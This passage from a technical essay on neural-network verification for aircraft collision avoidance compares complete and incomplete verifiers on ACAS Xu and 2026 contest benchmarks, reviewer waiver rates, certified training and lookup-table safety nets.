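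Rare failures are harder to judge. Bak and Tran's random simulations with converging altitudes produced about seven collisions in 150 million encounters, too few to affect an average much. But if two scheduled flights crossed every day in one of those geometries, the average would badly understate the danger. A proof would exclude such cases, but only within its assumptions. One assumption in Julian and Kochenderfer's model of horizontal encounters is that the intruder turns at no more than one degree per second. They relaxed limits of this kind until they could no longer prove safety, so even a network with a proof still carries some risk from aircraft that manoeuvre more sharply.

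Simulation can therefore answer the reply when the gap is large and the encounters are realistic. The reduction of more than half that Holland and colleagues reported would probably remain even if the model had fairly large errors, but a gap of 21 in 10 million probably wouldn't. Also, half of the designs that the incomplete method left unknown in the 100-design example violated the property, so someone who deployed one of them to gain $r_0 - r_1$ would have an even chance of deploying a faulty design.

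### When reviewers waive a missing proof

Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore a safety system. Smith (2013) reports in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that TCAS alerts so frequently during approaches to some closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its advisories. Reviewers who know that a verifier often fails on good components might similarly be tempted to ignore its results.

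Suppose that reviewers waive 10% of the unknowns, chosen without any insight into which designs are good. The incomplete method left 60 designs unknown, 30 of them violating, so reviewers accept 6 designs, of which 3 violate the property on average. The complete method with a time limit left 15 unknown, 5 of them violating. Reviewers accept 1.5 of those on average, and 0.5 violate the property. In general, if reviewers waive a fraction $w$ of the unknowns, and $V$ of the unknown designs violate the property, the expected number of violating designs in service is

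$$w\,V.$$

Completeness reduces $V$ from 30 to 5 by turning 25 of the unknowns into refutations. These refutations guide repair and now also add safety, because a reviewer who has seen an input on which the network fails can no longer assume that the verifier was just too weak.

The benefit depends on reviewers taking counterexamples seriously. If they also waived 10% of the refuted designs, perhaps arguing that the inputs were unrealistic, another 2.5 violating designs would enter service. The total would be 3, the same as with the incomplete method.

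The calculation also assumes the same waiver rate for both methods. In this example, two thirds of the complete method's unknowns are good designs, compared with half of the incomplete method's. Reviewers who noticed this might waive the complete method's unknowns more readily, but they would have to waive them six times as often as the incomplete method's before the complete method lost its advantage.

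The complete method's advantage is smaller if a project needs a fixed number of extra designs. Six waivers would admit 3 violating designs with the incomplete method and 2 with the complete one. Most of the reduction from 3 to 0.5 comes from having fewer unknowns to waive.

### How often engineers dismiss warnings

There seem to be no published waiver rates for neural network verification, but several studies have tracked how programmers handle warnings from static analysers, tools that look for faults in code without running it. Many of these tools are designed to find bugs rather than to prove there are none. *Quieting the Static* (2023) reports that most modern analysers let a developer silence a warning with a configuration file or a note in the code.

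*How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (Imtiaz, Murphy and Williams, 2019) examines 39,495 alerts from the commercial analyser Coverity in five open-source projects that had used it for at least five years. Developers could mark an alert as a false positive if the tool was wrong, or as intentional if the tool was right but they wanted the code that way.

| Project | Alerts | Fixed in the code | Marked false positive | Marked intentional | Still open |
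|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 17,133 | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 26.4% |
| Firefox | 12,945 | 48.4% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Samba | 4,186 | 27.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 21.6% |
| Kodi | 2,325 | 49.5% | 3.6% | 13.7% | 16.0% |
| Ovirt-engine | 2,906 | 31.3% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 3.7% |

The researchers couldn't determine why most of the remaining alerts disappeared, though an update to the tool was possibly one reason. The two kinds of dismissal together account for 4% of alerts in Samba, 51% in Ovirt-engine, and 14% across all five projects. A waiver rate of 10% is therefore plausible, although many of the dismissals were presumably correct. Developers agreed with the tool about the alerts they marked intentional but kept the code anyway, which suggests that they might also keep code after seeing a counterexample.

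In *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports*, Guo and Engler studied the effect of false alarms by following 2,125 Coverity reports on Linux from February 2006 to December 2007. Developers examined 61% of the reports and recorded a verdict, even if it was only "unsure". Across twelve types of check, those with more false positives tended to get less attention (rank correlation −0.49). For the two types with the highest false-positive rates, developers examined 72% of the reports from the first scan but only 37% and 41% of those from later scans.

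The pattern also appeared within individual files. After marking a report in a file as a false positive, developers examined 56% of the reports from the next scan of that file, compared with 67% after confirming a real bug. One developer told Guo and Engler that false positives "tend to lower the maintainer's trust of the tool". However, the rate was lowest, at 50%, for new reports in files where developers had ignored the previous ones. The study was observational, and some of the types with many false positives also required developers to read more code, which could explain part of the correlation.

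Ovirt-engine's developers marked by far the largest share of alerts as false positives, yet left the smallest share open. This doesn't fit a simple account in which false alarms lead developers to neglect alerts. Ovirt-engine's developers may have been more diligent than those of the other projects about recording verdicts.

These results apply only partly to certification. Code stays in the Linux kernel when a developer ignores a warning, but under the rejection rule a component stays out of service when a reviewer ignores an "unknown". Neglect in certification is therefore safe, at least where nothing worse stays in service, and only an active decision to accept the component does harm. This makes the figures for dismissals closer to a waiver rate than those for unread reports are. Even so, most of those programmers faced no regulator, and an approval for an aircraft would normally get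 far more scrutiny than a dismissal in a bug database.

### Controlling waivers by procedure

If waivers are the problem, an organisation can forbid them or make them harder to get, which may be cheaper than buying a complete verifier. In the example, reducing the waiver rate from 10% to 1% would cut the expected number of violating designs accepted with the incomplete method from 3 to 0.3, which is fewer than with the complete method at a 10% waiver rate.

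Requiring two signatures may not be enough to achieve this, because both reviewers would be looking at the same "unknown", with the same deadline and the same lack of evidence. If each approved 10% of cases independently, only 1% would get both approvals, but if the second reviewer always followed the first, the rate would stay at 10%. Guo and Engler suggest making developers examine difficult reports and perhaps requiring several people to sign off on each verdict, but they didn't test either policy.

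Google's experience offers some evidence that strict rules about warnings can work. Imtiaz and colleagues cite a study of its in-house analysers, which are required to produce warnings that developers can act on, and about 95% of their warnings meet that requirement. The rule constrains the analysers more than the developers. A software company can switch off a check that produces too many useless warnings, but an aircraft maker can't drop a required property because the verifier fails to reach a result on it.

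Airbus is a closer precedent. It requires every Astrée alarm to be resolved, and the engineers who describe this rule don't mention any exceptions. However, the tool's developers had helped them reduce the alarms to a handful. The case shows that a manufacturer can insist on resolving every alarm when few remain, but not that it would still do so if a verifier left 60 of every 100 designs undecided.

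## How many true properties incomplete methods leave unproved

In the 100-design example, which used invented numbers, the incomplete method left 60 designs undecided. On real networks, methods that compute bounds without splitting have failed to prove between about 1% and 100% of the true properties in a test set.

### Defining the gap

Take a collection of properties and let $T$ be the true ones. Let $C$ be the properties that a complete method proves within its time limit, and $I$ those that an incomplete method proves within its own. The gap is

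$$G = \frac{|C \setminus I|}{|T|},$$

the share of true properties that only the complete method proves. Both methods have to analyse the same networks on the same hardware, and the figure means little without the time limits.

In the example, the complete method proved 60 of the 70 good designs and the incomplete method proved 40. If the 60 include all of the 40, the incomplete method missed 20 designs that the complete method proved, or 29% of the good designs. Its 60 unknowns also include 30 bad designs that no sound method could have proved and 10 good designs that the complete method couldn't prove in time either.

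The share of all properties left undecided can also understate how many true properties a method fails to prove. In the text-classification benchmark of the 2026 contest, each property states that the network gives every point in a region the right label. Of the 1,080 properties, 418 are true and 662 are false. SuperSimple, which never splits, left 257 undecided, or 24% of the total. It had found counterexamples to all 662 false properties, so all 257 undecided properties were true, and it failed to prove 61% of the true properties.

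The size of $T$ is known exactly only if the complete method settles every case. If it had proved 60 designs, refuted 25 and left 15 open, and nobody knew the truth about them, there could be 60 to 75 good designs. The 20 extra proofs would then give a gap of 27% to 33%.

### Exact and approximate analysis of ACAS Xu

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared exact and approximate methods on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using two of the standard properties. Property 3 forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Property 4 forbids it when the intruder is straight ahead and flying in the same direction as one's own aircraft, but more slowly.

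Their main method uses star sets, which describe a region by linear constraints and preserve the dependencies between variables. The exact version can split a set in two at each unstable ReLU. The approximate version keeps a single, larger set, much as the triangle relaxation does. They also ran zonotopes, their own version of the incomplete verifier DeepPoly, and three complete tools from other groups: Reluplex, its successor Marabou, and ReluVal, which works with intervals and splits the input region. They ran all the methods on four cores of a desktop computer.

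| Method | Property 3: proved / refuted / unknown | Seconds | Property 4: proved / refuted / unknown | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 |
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 42 / 3 / 0 | 19,466 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 8,470 |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 |
| Approximate star | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 |
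| DeepPoly version | 19 / 0 / 26 | 72 | 0 / 0 / 45 | 7 |
| Zonotope | 2 / 0 / 43 | 3 | 1 / 0 / 44 | 5 |

(The paper's summary table gives 10 proofs for the DeepPoly version on property 3, but its text and its network-by-network results give 19.)

Each property is true of 42 networks and false of three. A sound method can't prove a false case, so a method that never refutes anything returns "unknown" for all three. Excluding those, the approximate star method left 13 true cases of property 3 and 10 of property 4 unproved, or 31% and 24% of the true cases. For zonotopes the shares are 95% and 98%.

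The exact method spent 1,163 seconds, or 85% of its total running time, on the 13 extra proofs for property 3. It refuted the three violating networks in about 7 seconds altogether. A designer who ran the approximate method first, and then the exact method only on the 16 networks left unknown, would have finished in a little over 20 minutes.

For property 4, the complete method took only 8 seconds longer than the incomplete one. ReluVal settled all 45 networks in 27 seconds, while the approximate star method took 19 seconds and left 13 of them undecided.

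The choice of complete method also matters, because some are far slower than others. On one network, a divide-and-conquer version of Marabou took more than 20 hours to prove property 3, while ReluVal took 97 seconds. With a limit of ten minutes per network, Reluplex would have proved property 3 for 31 networks, barely more than the 29 that the approximate method proved in about a second each. Those 31 would have included three that the approximate method missed and excluded one that it proved. The gap would then have been 3/42, or 7%, instead of 31%.

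Tran and colleagues describe their DeepPoly version as the looser of the two methods, yet oddly they list it as proving property 3 for three networks on which the approximate star method failed. Those three include the two on which the exact method took longest. If the list is right, running both incomplete methods would reduce the gap for property 3 to 10/42, or 24%, without any exact analysis.

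### Properties over wider regions

Tran and colleagues left properties 1 and 2 out of this comparison, partly because they take a long time to check. Property 1 concerns a distant, slow intruder, and Katz and colleagues could not settle it for every network. It puts no limit on the intruder's angle or heading, so the input region is wide and many ReLUs are likely to be unstable.

The 2026 results suggest how much splitting helps. The first 45 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark appear to test property 1 on each of the 45 networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT proved every one in under three seconds. SuperSimple proved none, a gap of 100%.

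On the whole ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck proved all 139 true properties, while SuperSimple proved 54 and left 61% unproved. Excluding the first 45 problems lowers this share to 43%.

SuperSimple ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics card, while the other three used a graphics card. The organisers chose machines of equal cost. With networks this small and a limit of 116 seconds, SuperSimple most likely tried all its methods before time ran out, so faster hardware would probably not have changed its result much.

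Exact analysis doesn't always finish either. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), it timed out on three networks for property 2, and over-approximation verified only some of the networks. Three years later, three tools settled all 186 problems in the benchmark, so the remaining unknowns for these properties now come from the choice of tool rather than a limit of complete methods.

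### Bearing life and taxiing

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark based on aircraft maintenance. The benchmark's networks use sensor measurements to estimate the remaining working life of a component, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump. An airline could use the estimate to replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals, and pilots could see it in flight.

The three convolutional networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Collins specified three kinds of property. Robustness properties require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in a consistent direction when the readings shift by 5 to 20%. "If-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever certain inputs do.

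Of the 62 problems, 45 are true and 17 false. Seven tools settled all 62. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, proved all 45 true properties but found none of the counterexamples. Under the rejection rule, a designer using CORA would have accepted the same cases as one using the overall winner. These results don't measure how many true properties a single pass of bounds would leave unproved, because all eight tools use more than a single pass and the results include no score for SuperSimple.

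Another aviation benchmark uses networks that steer an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A full image has thousands of pixels, so the designers joined the controller to a second network that generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The properties require the steering output to stay within a band around the output of a simple linear model.

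Eight sound verifiers proved all 59 true properties. SuperSimple proved 14, leaving 76% unproved. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters, within the size range of the bearing-life networks, but only four inputs. A verifier can therefore divide the input region into small boxes without creating too many to check, which probably explains why so many different complete tools succeeded.

### Training a network to be easy to prove

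A designer with a weak verifier can also narrow the gap from the other side, by changing the network. Suppose a network should compute $1 - |x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and does so exactly:

$$y = 1 - \operatorname{relu}(x) - \operatorname{relu}(-x).$$

The required property, $y \ge -0.5$, is true because $y$ never falls below 0. Interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach 1 at once, so it can only show that $y \ge -1$ and returns "unknown". The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs by $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add up to 1 for every $x$. This gives $y \ge 0$, which proves the property.

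To prove the property with interval bounds, the designer could multiply both ReLUs by some $c$ below 1. The interval bound becomes $1 - 2c$, which is at least $-0.5$ if $c \le 0.75$. But at $c = 0.75$ the network outputs 0.25 at $x = 1$, where the right answer is 0. With the triangle relaxation, the designer can prove the property without changing the network, so the output at $x = 1$ stays correct.

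*Certified training* makes this kind of adjustment automatically. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss on altered inputs that an attack has found, which makes the network harder to fool but not necessarily easier to verify. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss over the whole region, usually computed with intervals. Loose bounds raise this number, so training favours weights that give tight bounds.

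The two approaches can be mixed. Let $z$ be the margin by which the correct label outscores another one. An attack finds an altered input with a small margin, $z_{\text{adv}}$, and the verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound, $\underline{z}$. One of the losses in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) applies the usual training loss to

$$(1-w)\,z_{\text{adv}} + w\,\underline{z}.$$

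With $w = 0$ this is adversarial training, and with $w = 1$ the network trains entirely on the guaranteed bound. Values in between let the designer choose how much to penalise looseness. MTL-IBP, a method from the same work, mixes the two losses instead of the two margins.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports that training networks with tighter bounds often gives worse results than training with looser ones. It cites earlier work that found tighter bounds can jump or change sharply as the weights change, which makes the loss hard to reduce step by step. Intervals, the loosest bounds, are still the most effective choice for training. Researchers therefore tend to train networks with intervals and then check them with a much stronger verifier.

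### What easier proofs cost in accuracy

Mao and colleagues retrained one seven-layer convolutional network design with several methods. They compared the results by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. Earlier papers often compared certified accuracies obtained with different verifiers and time budgets, so Mao and colleagues used one verifier, the complete tool MN-BaB, for all the methods.

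The results below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A radius of 2/255 means each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. "Survives attack" is the share of images that the model labelled correctly and for which the researchers found no altered version that it mislabelled. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Radius 2/255: ordinary accuracy | Certified | Survives attack | Radius 8/255: ordinary accuracy | Certified | Survives attack |
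|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| Intervals (IBP) | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| Intervals and linear bounds (CROWN-IBP) | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| Intervals on a small box (SABR) | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| Attack and intervals (MTL-IBP) | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |

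With ordinary training, the same design reaches 91.27%.

The true share of robust images lies between the certified share and the share that survives attack. At radius 2/255, these differ by only 0.11 points for the interval-trained network, so MN-BaB left almost no images undecided. They differ by 3.28 points for the MTL-IBP network, which is harder to verify. However, MN-BaB proved 8 points more images robust for the MTL-IBP network than for the interval-trained one, and the MTL-IBP network is also 11 points more accurate on ordinary images.

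Attacks failed on 72% of the adversarially trained network's images, so many of its robustness properties are probably true. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB on only the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and it proved none of the properties. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. Still, MN-BaB is a complete verifier, and on this network, which was not trained to be easy to verify, it returned only unknowns or refutations.

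At radius 8/255, about 36% of images survive attack whether the network was trained with PGD or MTL-IBP. Training with MTL-IBP lowers ordinary accuracy by 24 points, but it allows a verifier to prove robustness for nearly all of those images. Pure interval training lowers ordinary accuracy by 30 points and reaches almost the same certified accuracy.

On easier tasks, training a network to be verifiable loses almost no accuracy. For handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, interval training reaches 98.87% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.47% for PGD, and MN-BaB certified 98.26% of the images. The loss is larger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ordinary training classifies 47.96% of those images correctly, compared with 35.97% for MTL-IBP and 26.77% for interval training.

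These are all image classifiers with thousands of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and complete verifiers can prove or disprove every standard property on them, even though nobody trained the networks to be easy to verify. A designer of a network with few inputs may therefore not need certified training if a complete verifier is available.

### When even complete verifiers run out of time

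Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six more networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 contest and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, or 5%. The two networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 differ only in width:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
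| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images. The wide network is more accurate and could be either more robust than the standard network or much less robust. The rejection rule counts each timeout as a failure, so the standard network scores almost 6 points higher under it. A faster verifier might reverse the order.

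Kaulen then picked 60 problems from these runs for the contest, ten for each network, and deliberately included many slow ones. Eighteen of the 60 had timed out. The contest's time limit was much shorter, about six minutes on average.

| Tool | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 |
| Vibecheck | 22 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 |
| PyRAT | 6 |
| SuperSimple | 0 |

SuperSimple's attack found 11 counterexamples, as many as any tool found, but its bounds proved none of the 27 properties known to be true, a gap of 100%. This overstates the gap for typical images because of how Kaulen chose the problems, and the lack of a graphics card may have affected the result on networks of this size. Even so, training a network for interval bounds evidently doesn't make its properties provable by bounds alone when an attack supplies part of the training loss. Complete tools also differ widely from one another.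 PyRAT would have left 21 of the 27 true properties unproved.

ReluSplitter, a benchmark developed by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, does the opposite of certified training. It turns a network's stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing what the network computes, so a true property stays true but becomes harder to prove. On a mixture of original and altered networks, the two best tools proved all 96 true properties and SuperSimple proved 28. A designer who rejected an altered network because of an "unknown" result would be rejecting it for the way its weights are arranged rather than its behavior.

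### The gap across the 2026 contest

The same calculation works for other kinds of network in the contest. The table counts the properties that α,β-CROWN proved as the known true ones, which assumes that all its proofs are correct. It leaves out benchmarks designed to expose bugs and benchmarks whose proposers removed or deliberately thinned out the easy cases.

| Benchmark | Known true | Proved by SuperSimple | Gap |
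|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 | 1% |
| Image classifiers trained three ways (CORA) | 25 | 21 | 16% |
| Digit classifier with sheared images | 64 | 53 | 17% |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 54 | 61% |
| Text classifiers | 418 | 161 | 61% |
| ReluSplitter | 96 | 28 | 71% |
| Power-grid predictions | 62 | 17 | 73% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 59 | 14 | 76% |
| Database and video-streaming predictions | 194 | 26 | 87% |
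| Object detection | 66 | 8 | 88% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 6 | 0 | 100% |

Wide input regions seem to explain part of the gap. In the last benchmark, the property must hold over a controller's entire state space, and SuperSimple proved none of the six true cases. The digit classifier and CORA benchmarks involve small changes to single images, and their gaps are below 20%. The pattern isn't reliable, since object detection also involves small changes to single images and has a gap of 88%.

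A designer therefore can't assume that a gap measured in one application will be the same in another. Even for aircraft alone, the figures range from 24% for approximate star sets on property 4 to 100% for SuperSimple on what appears to be property 1.

### What the best tool could not settle

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, leaving 209, or 6.2%, without a correct result. One of those was a wrong answer and the rest were unknowns or timeouts. Grouped by type of network, the results are:

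| Type of network | Problems | Not solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,662 | 28 | 1.7% |
| Convolutional | 1,087 | 102 | 9.4% |
| Transformers and other complex networks | 624 | 79 | 12.7% |

All 28 failures on fully connected networks come from the CORA benchmark. Its networks have 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters, and its proposers limited each problem to 30 seconds to encourage fast verification. α,β-CROWN settled every problem in the other fully connected benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, whose networks have 13,000 parameters each.

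Among the complex networks, 77 of the 79 failures involve vision transformers, which classify images using a mechanism called attention. These transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to as little as one pixel, which makes them easier to prove. The transformers multiply variables together and use smooth functions, so the argument that splitting on ReLUs must eventually finish doesn't apply to them.

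Among the convolutional networks too, size is a poor predictor of how many problems go unsolved. For the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 40 of 200 problems went unsolved, as did 23 of 200 for a similar TinyImageNet network. Three traffic-sign classifiers have fewer than 2 million parameters each, but most of their weights can only be 1 or $-1$. No tool proved any property of these classifiers. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the 45 properties and left 9 open.

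The failure rates for particular benchmarks are higher than a designer should expect on ordinary inputs. For the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, the proposers removed images that simple bounds could already prove. Kaulen's certified networks give some idea of how much selection matters. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of all the test images, but failed to settle 22 of the 60 selected problems (37%) under the shorter contest time limit.

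The properties in most of the 77 open transformer problems are probably true, because the proposers also removed nearly all the images for which a strong attack could find a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 77, but nobody has been able to check them. A designer who trusts only α,β-CROWN and follows the rejection rule would count all 77 as failures. More running time may not change that, because the tool has no completeness guarantee on these networks.

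## Using an approved lookup table where no proof was found

A designer can hand a network's unproved regions to a more trusted system instead of rejecting the whole network, as Clavière and colleagues suggested. For ACAS Xu, that system is the lookup table that its networks imitate. The product's standard defines the table, so engineers know the correct advisories in advance. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls this the simplest situation in which to look for a certification strategy.

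*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller built on this principle. Neural networks produce the advisory in most encounters. A *safety net* stores the parts of the table that cover the remaining encounters, where nobody has shown that the network agrees with the table. For each advisory, a check module uses the inputs to select between the two.

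### Comparing the network with the table

Damour and colleagues cut the input space into boxes. Each box runs from one value in the table to the next along every input, so the table has an entry at every corner. For each box $l$, they tried to prove

$$\text{decisions}_{\text{network}}(l) \subseteq \text{decisions}_{\text{table}}(l).$$

The left side is the set of advisories the network can give anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set the table gives at the corners. In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, so the network must give that advisory throughout. In the other 13%, it may give any of the corner advisories at any point.

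Damour and colleagues say their system's outputs will be "exactly the same as LUT" (lookup table), but the property doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the table advises a strong left turn at one corner of a box and a strong right turn at the others. A network that advises a strong right turn everywhere in the box satisfies the property, even though it disagrees with the table at the first corner.

The verification covered a reduced problem, with the own aircraft at 438 ft/s, the intruder at 414 ft/s and vertical separation already lost. Only the distance, the angle to the intruder and its heading could vary, and their ranges were divided into 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, was run first. Reluplex and Planet, which are complete verifiers, were then run on the boxes that DeepPoly had left "unknown". Boxes that still had no proof were assigned to the safety net, which uses the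 approved lookup table.

| Network | DeepPoly | Proved by DeepPoly | Reluplex and Planet | Failed boxes | Safety net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape as in the Reluplex study | 14 min | 77.2% | 63 h | 24,057 | 564 kB |
| One extra layer | 15 min | 78.7% | 48 h | 6,912 | 162 kB |
| Layers narrowing from 128 nodes to 16 | 16 min | 78.2% | 56 h | 1,664 | 39 kB |

(A sentence in the paper gives different safety-net sizes, but the box counts agree with the ones here.)

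For the network with the extra layer, DeepPoly left about 64,750 boxes undecided. The complete solvers proved 89% of these, so those were false alarms. They proved 65% for the first network and 97% for the third. On average, the complete solvers spent 2.7 seconds on each box they received, about 900 times as long as DeepPoly. The paper doesn't separate failed boxes with a counterexample from those where the solvers ran out of time, and the controller treats both the same way.

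DeepPoly was quick where the competing advisories' scores were far apart. Most of the boxes that needed the complete solvers were in areas where ACAS Xu orders a turn.

Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds as the worst case "most of the time", because the decisions for slower aircraft are similar. That isn't a proof, and ACAS Xu also has to handle much faster aircraft. The researchers acknowledge that a real safety net would have to cover every situation.

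### How an "unknown" fits into the certification argument

Damour and colleagues also wrote an *assurance case*, a structured argument in which evidence supports claims and those claims support larger ones. It has 120 elements and addresses the objectives of ARP4754A, the guidance for developing aircraft systems.

One claim is that the designers have identified and mitigated every real-world situation in which the network isn't robust. To support the claim that they identified them all, they have to show that they defined the property correctly, that the boxes cover the whole input space and that they formally checked the property in each box. The switch to the lookup table supports the claim that they mitigated them.

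An "unknown" result doesn't weaken this argument. Any box without a proof goes into the safety net, which therefore contains every box where the network violates the property, along with some where it doesn't. The argument would hold even if DeepPoly were the only verifier. A false proof would invalidate it, because the network would then handle a box where it violates the property. Reluplex's rounding errors make false proofs possible, and the designers could have reduced the risk by leaving more boxes to the table.

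The argument also assumes that the table is the right reference. The assurance case supports this by pointing to the table's place in an aviation standard, but it cites DO-385, which covers the airliner version, rather than DO-386, the standard for ACAS Xu. It also records a *defeater*, a reason why a conclusion might fail: even a correct imitation of the table might not be enough to validate the requirements. Damour and colleagues respond with simulations that compare how the network and the table behave in operation.

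Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) applied further assurance-case patterns to ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*. They worked from their interpretation of a draft of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, and warn that parts of the argument might have to change. Their argument is therefore a proposal for how to persuade an authority, and a weaker precedent than an approved product would be.

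### How large are the networks?

In this design, completeness affects memory because every extra proof removes a box from the safety net. The whole system has to fit on the aircraft's computer, so a designer needs to know how much memory the networks take before working out how many boxes could stay unproved.

Damour and colleagues give 122.4 MB for the 45 networks with the extra layer, which appears to be 45 times too large. The networks have 713,475 parameters in total, which need 2.72 MiB at 4 bytes each (a MiB is about 5% more than a MB), and 2.72 times 45 is exactly 122.4. The sizes they give for the other two sets of networks, 102.6 MB and 217.8 MB, contain the same factor, so someone probably multiplied by the number of networks twice.

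Other sources support the smaller figure. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the original paper, later reported a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB, and Katz and colleagues had also reported less than 3 MB for their 45 networks.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* nevertheless repeats the larger figure and partly attributes it to "large regression networks". But the horizontal networks in that study have more parameters each (21,105, compared with 15,855), and all 40 together take only 3.22 MiB.

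### What the complete solvers bought

The safety net stores a lower and an upper limit for each input at 4 bytes per number, so a box with three inputs takes 24 bytes, not counting the advisory, which would add at least a byte. At 24 bytes each, all 304,000 boxes take 7.3 MB, so the safety net would have fitted easily into the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer even if the verifiers had proved nothing. DeepPoly alone would have reduced it to 1.6 MB, and 48 hours of complete solving saved another 1.4 MB for the network with the extra layer.

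Letting the speeds vary adds many more boxes. The table has 12 values for each aircraft's speed (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). That makes 11 intervals for each, or 121 combinations, so the number of boxes rises from 304,000 to 36.784 million. (Damour and colleagues write this number with a decimal comma, which makes it look a thousand times larger.) Each box then has five inputs and takes 40 bytes.

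The reduced problem also covers only one of the table's ten values for the time until vertical separation is lost. The last two rows below are based on the assumption that the verifiers would leave the same share of boxes unproved as they did for the network with the extra layer.

| Problem | Boxes | Safety net if nothing is proved | With DeepPoly only | With the complete solvers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
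| Fixed speeds, one time value | 304,000 | 7.3 MB | 1.6 MB | 0.17 MB |
| Variable speeds, one time value | 36.8 million | 1,471 MB | 313 MB | 33 MB |
| Variable speeds, ten time values | 368 million | 14,714 MB | 3,134 MB | 335 MB |

Let $M$ be the available memory, $m$ the size of the networks, $b$ the bytes per box and $B$ the number of boxes. The share of boxes that can stay unproved is at most

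$$\frac{M - m}{b\,B}.$$

For variable speeds and one time value, this is $(512 - 3)/1471$, or about 35%. With the mistaken network size of 122 MB, it would be 26%. DeepPoly left 21% of the boxes unproved in the reduced problem, so its safety net would fit in either case if that share stayed the same. The share might well grow, though, because a box that also spans a range of speeds contains more possible inputs, which tends to loosen DeepPoly's bounds.

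The 512 MB budget is also generous. It is the entire memory of an airliner's flight management computer, which must also run other software, whereas ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. If the designer could use only 100 MB, the complete solvers' safety net would fit but DeepPoly's would be too large. Under the same assumptions, this is true for any budget between about 36 and 316 MB.

With all ten time values, the safety net would also fit in 512 MB only with the complete solvers. It would take up 335 MB with them and more than 3 GB without them. But the solving would take more than six years at the original speed, compared with about 13 days for DeepPoly. Many computers could share the work, since the verifiers can check each box separately.

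These results depend heavily on the storage format. Every box lies on a fixed grid, so a 4-byte number could identify it and one more byte could store the advisory. At 5 bytes per box, the boxes DeepPoly left unknown across all ten time values would take 392 MB, which fits even if the complete solvers resolved none of them.

A designer could also do without the network. Any corner advisory satisfies the property, so the designer could store just one advisory for each box, in a fixed order. This takes one byte per box, or 368 MB for the whole problem, and requires no verifier. Using the network with the complete solvers and the 5-byte format would reduce the total to about 45 MB, but the system would fit without the network.

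### Checking every grid point

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center describe another way to do without a verifier. Their controller rounds each input to the nearest point on the table's grid before the check module or the network receives it. The network therefore receives only a finite set of inputs, and the researchers ran it on all of them. Wherever its advisory differed from the table's, they stored the table's advisory as an exception.

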